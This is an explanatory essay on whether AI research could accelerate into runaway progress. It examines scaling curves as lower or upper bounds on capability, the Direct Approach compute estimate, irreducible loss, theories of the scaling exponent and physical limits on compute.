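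Eth and Davidson argue that developers can use part of an efficiency gain to shorten training runs. After a 30-fold gain, they could cut the length of a run to a third and use the remaining factor of ten to train a better model. If the first run took three months and each later run took two-thirds as long as the one before, all the runs together would take no more than nine months. Developers would have a strong reason to prefer shorter runs, since a model could be out of date before a long run ended. They could also improve an existing model through post-training, though Chan and colleagues find no direct evidence on how much these methods can achieve.

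Tasks that AI cannot do would cause a different delay because, by Amdahl's law, they would limit the overall speed-up no matter how fast the rest of the work became. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which sufficiently fast automation overcomes such bottlenecks, but the model covers both hardware and software research, and there is no good evidence on which tasks will take longest to automate.

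Data could run short as well. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. Models can generate their own training data where a computer can check the results, as it can in much of AI research. In biology, however, feedback often has to come from slow and costly experiments. A runaway in AI research could therefore produce systems far better at AI research than at medicine.

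### AI research by AI in 2026

AI systems already do a significant part of this work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that the company's model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August. Chan and colleagues put the share at 1% in March and describe this as work that Claude completed with only high-level human supervision.

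The figure, which Anthropic produced using ratings from its own models, measures who leads the work, not how much faster research has become. If Claude did 26% of the original work instantly and the rest then took as long as before, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if Claude mainly leads easier tasks or ones that nobody would otherwise have paid for. The figure also provides no information about r, which depends on how much new efficiency the research produces.

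In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI help had made AI research at the company significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Claude was already writing a large majority of the company's new code by then, so writing code is evidently only one of the things that limit research.

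Choosing what to try next may matter more. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. Better choices would make each experiment more useful, which is one way to compensate for a shortage of chips. But the test judged single decisions, and Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

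Chan and colleagues conclude that the productivity gains have not reached the level needed for a runaway but are probably approaching it. To estimate r better, they want companies to disclose how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Anthropic has begun publishing measurements of how it allocates compute. One year's figures would fill a gap in Whitfill and Wu's data, but estimating σ also requires knowing how the split changes as AI labour gets cheaper.

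## Whether a scaling curve bounds future capability from below or from above

Forecasts of runaway progress in AI research extend today's scaling curves far beyond any model trained so far. Some people treat such a curve as a lower bound on future capability because they expect better methods to get more from the same compute, while others treat it as an upper bound because they expect every method to run into the same diminishing returns.

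### What a measured curve proves

Let P*(C) be the best performance that any method could reach with compute C. Nobody can measure P* directly, since that would require trying every possible method. But if a model trained with compute C performs at level P, then P*(C) is at least P. Every point on a measured curve is therefore a lower bound on what is possible at that level of compute.

Extra compute cannot lower P*, because a developer can leave it unused. Past results therefore also give a lower bound for larger budgets, but that bound does not rise with the budget. In Amodei's example, a $100 million model solves 60% of the coding tasks, so a $1 billion budget can achieve at least 60%. The 80% figure is a forecast made by extending the line. It could be too high or too low, so it is neither a lower nor an upper bound.

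Such forecasts can be good, as when OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models with less than a thousandth of its compute. They can also disagree badly. Gwern Branwen, in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), extended a power law with no irreducible loss and found that a model with a thousand times GPT-3's compute would lower the loss from 1.73 to 1.24, a fall of 0.49. The Chinchilla formula does include an irreducible loss:

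L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. If developers divide compute in the best way, this formula predicts a fall of only 0.17 for the same thousandfold increase. The two formulas describe different collections of text, which may explain part of the gap.

Ethan Caballero argues that S-curves extrapolate poorly and recommends "broken" scaling laws, which join several power laws with smooth bends. These formulas are more flexible, but no formula fitted to the tested models will predict a bend that lies beyond the largest of them and has no detectable effect on their results.

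### More from the same compute

GPT-3 shows how far a measured result can fall short of P*. Branwen described its design as obsolete, dating from early 2018. The model learned only by predicting the next token of text. Its tokenization made arithmetic harder, and poor prompts lowered its benchmark scores.

OpenAI also divided the compute inefficiently between model size and training data. As *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* points out, all eight sizes of GPT-3 were trained on 300 billion tokens. By the Chinchilla formula, a smaller model trained on more text could have matched the loss of the largest version, which has 175 billion parameters, with about a third of the compute. The original curve was a valid lower bound on capability, but a developer could have beaten it without a new architecture.

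Post-training can raise a point on the curve. Davidson and others found a 5- to 30-fold gain for a typical technique in 2023. At the average slope found by Ho and colleagues, that gain adds 0.27 to 0.58 units of ability, or a quarter to just over half of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The tenfold estimate for early reasoning models falls in the same range. Several techniques together may add less than the sum of their separate gains, since some fix the same weaknesses.

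These comparisons need to count all the compute, including what reasoning models use for reinforcement learning and for generating each answer. For a distilled model, they should also include the compute used to train its teacher model.

### The Direct Approach

*Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a scaling law to estimate the most compute that a task could require. The estimate is based on how much training a model would need to imitate human work so closely that a trained expert could not tell the difference over a long stretch of text. A model that could do this for scientific papers could presumably do the written part of a scientist's job.

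*A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, a post that introduces this "Direct Approach", notes that a model can also be superhuman at a task while being easy to tell apart from a person. Perfect imitation is therefore sufficient for competence but not necessary, so the compute needed for imitation is an upper bound on the compute needed for competence. This gives a lower bound on what that much compute can achieve, which is consistent with the optimistic reading of scaling curves.

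The calculation starts from the reducible loss R. If the irreducible loss equals the true unpredictability of human writing, then R measures how far the model's predictions are from the real pattern of that writing. (The technical name for this distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.) Now imagine an ideal judge who knows both patterns and reads a text one token at a time. Each token shifts the logarithm of the judge's odds by about R on average. To be ten times more confident in the right answer, the judge needs a total shift of ln(10), or 2.3, which takes about

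k = 2.3/R

tokens. A human judge is less perceptive and may need s times as much text, so k = 2.3·s/R. Substituting the scaling law R = (K/C)^α gives

C = K · (k/(2.3·s))^(1/α).

With the Chinchilla exponent of about 0.154, making the text ten times longer multiplies the required compute by about 3 million. The table below is an original calculation from the Chinchilla formula.

| Length of text that must pass as human | Compute needed, ideal judge | Compute needed, judge who needs ten times as much text |
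|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 2 × 10^30 | 8 × 10^23 |
| 1,000 tokens | 8 × 10^36 | 2 × 10^30 |
| 10,000 tokens | 3 × 10^43 | 8 × 10^36 |

The answer depends heavily on how long the text must be and how perceptive the judge is, and nobody knows either number well. One estimate from the online discussion of the method put a reasonable hard upper bound at about 10^40 operations and a central range at 10^30 to 10^35, using the methods of 2022. The largest training runs today are probably around 10^26 to 10^27. Because the upper bound is so far above current training runs, the task could need a little more compute than they use or a trillion times more.

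The method's developers were also cautious, calling it "a very speculative framework" in the post. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* combines the bound with trends in computing and algorithms to forecast when transformative AI will arrive, but includes a warning that the results are not its authors' overall view of the timing.

The Direct Approach requires a model's predictions to come close to the real pattern of human writing, much closer than any person's could. This strict condition helps explain why the resulting bound is so loose. It also answers one reader's objection that a low loss cannot be a sign of human-level reasoning because language models probably already predict text better than people do.

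A harder objection to answer is that important scientific papers go beyond earlier ones, so a model that matches the general pattern of past papers might write convincing papers without making discoveries. A perceptive enough judge would notice, but satisfying that judge would require a very low loss on scientific papers in particular, and the available curve comes from a broad mixture of text.

### Ways the bound can fail

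The calculation assumes that developers can keep adding human text. Under the Chinchilla formula, training with 2 × 10^30 operations requires about 10^16 tokens, more than 800 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 used. Vladimir Nesov, who often writes about AI scaling, estimated in a reply to _liminaldrift that there would be enough natural text until sometime between 2026 and 2028, though it would not be very good.

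If the data runs out, more compute may not help. Suppose a developer has only the 14.8 trillion tokens used for DeepSeek-V3 and trains ever larger models on them. The data term of the Chinchilla formula stays at 0.084 however large N becomes. An ideal judge could identify such a model after about 27 tokens, or after about 52 if the model had trained on ten times as much data. No finite amount of compute would let the model pass as human for 1,000 tokens, so the Direct Approach would give no upper bound. Synthetic data might keep capabilities rising, but it is not a fresh sample of the human writing that the model has to imitate.

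A small error in the irreducible loss can also make the calculation useless. To pass an ideal judge for 1,000 tokens, a model needs a reducible loss of about 0.0023. The Chinchilla formula gives the irreducible loss to only two decimal places, and an error of 0.01 is more than four times the reducible loss the model needs.

A scaling curve can be too optimistic if it is based on a method that stops working at scale. Branwen notes that complicated optimizers tend to lose their advantage as developers process more data in each training step. A curve fitted to small models trained with such an optimizer would therefore overestimate the performance of large ones. The shortfall is limited if a simpler method still works, because the developer can return to it and rely on its less favourable curve.

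Finally, the loss can keep falling without bringing the skills people want. Branwen describes how a model that predicts text one character at a time might learn. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits per character, and learning how often letters and spaces occur cuts this to about 5, though the model still writes gibberish. Much later, learning to match pronouns to names lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character, yet any reader would notice the difference.

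Some important skills barely affect the average loss. Suppose a skill matters for one token in a thousand, and a model without it has an extra loss of 2 on that token. The missing skill adds only 0.002 to the average. At a thousand times GPT-3's compute, the Chinchilla formula still leaves a reducible loss of about 0.09, as much as 45 missing skills of this kind would add. A model might use extra compute to memorise more names and facts before it learns any of these skills.

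Branwen listed this among the reasons to doubt scaling before GPT-3, and took GPT-3's new abilities as good evidence against that concern. Later models have strengthened that evidence. Still, no one could have predicted from the loss curve which abilities would appear, so benchmark results remain necessary.

### Irreducible loss and ability

No amount of compute can push a scaling curve below the irreducible loss, but this limits only how well a model can predict a particular kind of data, not how capable it can become in general. For example, no predictor of a fair die, however intelligent, can achieve an average loss below ln(6), or about 1.79.

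In chess, a program that predicts amateurs' moves will always mispredict some, because two amateurs may choose different moves in the same position. A program trained to win can still play far better than any of them. Developers likewise reward success when they train language models on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. Perfect imitation of human text would not guarantee success on those problems.

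Even for prediction, the irreducible loss in a formula depends on the set-up. A model given only a few hundred words cannot use a clue from the previous chapter, so a name that the clue would make easy to predict may look random. Giving the model a longer passage can reduce a loss that seemed irreducible.

Some tasks have limits that intelligence cannot remove. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), argue that long-term strategy resembles weather forecasting. Skill helps up to some horizon, beyond which even the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb.

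The mathematics of chaotic systems supports part of this. If a small initial error δ grows as e^(λt), it reaches an unacceptable size Δ after

t = ln(Δ/δ)/λ.

Each tenfold improvement in the initial measurement therefore extends the forecast by the same amount of time, about 6.6 days if errors double every two days. These returns are also logarithmic, but they come from the system people are trying to predict, so a better learning algorithm would not change them.

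Barak and Edelman conclude that AI will have its greatest advantage in short-horizon work, such as engineering. A reader replied that an AI would need only one long-term strategy that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that none exists. A limit on forecasting also does not restrict how quickly an AI can react to events it failed to predict.

### Theories of the exponent

If something about the data fixed the scaling exponent, better algorithms could lower the constant but could never make the curve steeper. A 2021 theory by Yasaman Bahri and others gives one reason this might happen. Suppose that the data vary in d independent ways and that a model handles a new example by interpolating between similar training examples. With D randomly chosen examples, the distance between neighbours shrinks as D^(−1/d). If the error is proportional to the p-th power of that distance, it falls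 as

D^(−p/d).

More complicated data have a larger d and therefore a smaller exponent. For example, if p is 2, ten times as much data cuts the error by 90% when d is 2 but by only about 21% when d is 20.

This result assumes that the pattern is smooth enough for interpolation to work and that the examples arrive at random. A 2022 study by Ben Sorscher and others changed the second assumption by discarding uninformative examples. In a simple mathematical model, a good enough rule for choosing examples made the error fall faster than any power law. In their image recognition experiments, error also fell faster than a power law over some ranges, although many practical ways of choosing examples worked poorly on a large dataset.

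A simple search problem shows why the choice of examples matters. Suppose a learner wants to find an unknown cut-off between 0 and 1, and each example reveals whether one number is above or below it. After twenty random examples, the interval known to contain the cut-off is typically about a tenth wide. If the learner instead tests the midpoint of the remaining interval each time, twenty examples narrow it to about one millionth. The interval shrinks exponentially with the number of examples when the learner chooses them this way, but only as a power law when they are random.

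Language is much more complicated than a cut-off on a line, and nobody knows how to choose training text this efficiently. The theories still help explain why ordinary training follows a power law, but they would be upper bounds only if they covered every way of selecting or creating data. Epoch AI notes that better data could change the slope of the curve.

### The exchange about a floor

Barak and Edelman also suggest that fundamental scaling laws may limit what any AI can achieve with a given amount of data and compute. If so, an AI that kept rewriting its own code without more hardware would hit diminishing returns. They cite the curves from the Kaplan and Chinchilla studies as evidence, but each curve describes only one training recipe, and Chinchilla's recipe improved on Kaplan's.

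In a long comment under the essay, a reader objects similarly that such curves tend to fall with further research, and says this is the whole point. The commenter appears to be Paul Christiano, since a later reply links to one of his essays as the commenter's own.

Edelman replied, describing the opinions as his own and "not Boaz's". He wrote that architecture changes usually seemed to have little effect on the exponent, so more compute could make up for a worse method. He asked whether Christiano had seen evidence that achievable scaling laws had no "floor", a lowest loss that any method could reach with a given amount of compute.

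Christiano replied that he also thinks of research as multiplying the value of compute. His conservative guess was that doubling research effort cuts the compute needed by a factor of four, compared with a factor of about thirty for the cost of semiconductors. These figures correspond to r = 2 and r = 4.9 in the notation used earlier. Both are above the threshold of 1, so he expected that explosive growth could continue until returns became much worse.

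Edelman's evidence about exponents would not establish a floor on the loss even if it were right. In the formula R = (K/C)^α, better methods can keep lowering K while α stays fixed, which keeps reducing the loss at a given C. Later experiments by Gundlach and colleagues also weaken the evidence, because they found different exponents for LSTMs and Transformers.

Some floor must exist, because a model cannot learn a fact without processing some data relevant to it. But neither side offered a way to calculate how far above that floor current methods are. In a separate comment, Barak said the claim was less about the shape of the curves than about possible limits on what software alone can achieve, and agreed that these limits were not certain.

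Barak also suggested that the power of AI systems is roughly proportional to the logarithm of their size. Christiano proposed measuring it in workers instead, by asking how many times more of the original models would be as useful as a group of models each twice as large. Barak calculated that the break-even number is four, because doubling a model's size and training data quadruples the compute. Christiano thought the true number was usually higher. If so, larger models do more useful work per unit of compute even though their test scores rise only logarithmically.

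### Hardware and the remaining algorithmic gains

Physics provides firmer limits, but they apply to the amount of compute and not to what a developer can do with it. The best known is the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, about 3 × 10^(−21) joules at room temperature. According to the 2026 LessWrong estimate that equates a tenfold increase in effective compute with about 50 IQ points, processors could improve by about five orders of magnitude before reaching this limit. Another online estimate is only three. The room for improvement depends partly on how many bits a chip must erase for each arithmetic operation. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle get around the limit.

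The LessWrong author uses these limits to argue that the 18 orders of magnitude needed for an IQ of 1,000 may be physically out of reach. Better hardware might supply five of these, and the author would be surprised if algorithms supplied many more than five. Data centres already use about 1% of the world's electricity, so building more of them could add perhaps two without dramatic economic growth. These estimates total 12 orders of magnitude, which would bring the AI to an IQ of about 700.

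This conclusion does not hold across the estimate's full range of 25 to 100 IQ points per tenfold increase. Reaching an IQ of 1,000 takes nine orders of magnitude at 100 points, which is within the 12 available, but 36 at 25 points. An IQ far above anything human tests can measure also has no clear meaning.

The allowance for algorithms is the weakest part of the calculation because it has no physical basis. Ho and others estimated a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, which is more than four orders of magnitude. Developers would use up another five orders of magnitude in five years if software improved tenfold a year, or in about ten and a half years if it improved threefold a year. Progress beyond those five orders would show that the allowance was too low, but a slowdown would be harder to interpret because researchers might have exhausted only one family of methods.

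Hardness results from computer science could in principle set a stricter limit, but none shows how well the best possible learning algorithm would perform on ordinary work.

| Claim | What supports it | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| A given amount of compute can achieve at least the measured performance | Models that developers have already trained | Leaked test answers, or compute that the measurement left out |
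| The curve continues beyond the tested range | Fits that have held over several orders of magnitude | A bend in the curve or a shortage of useful data |
| Imitating human work needs at most a certain amount of compute | The Direct Approach, if its scaling law holds | Too little human text, or a small error in the irreducible loss |
| Irreducible loss limits ability | Only the limit on predicting a particular kind of data | Systems that outperform the people whose data they can't fully predict, as in chess |
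| Better methods cannot make the curve steeper | Theories that assume randomly chosen data | Data selection or a new architecture that improves the exponent at frontier scale |
| About 12 orders of magnitude of effective compute remain | The Landauer limit, current electricity use and a guess about algorithms | Reversible computing, much greater power production or larger algorithmic gains |
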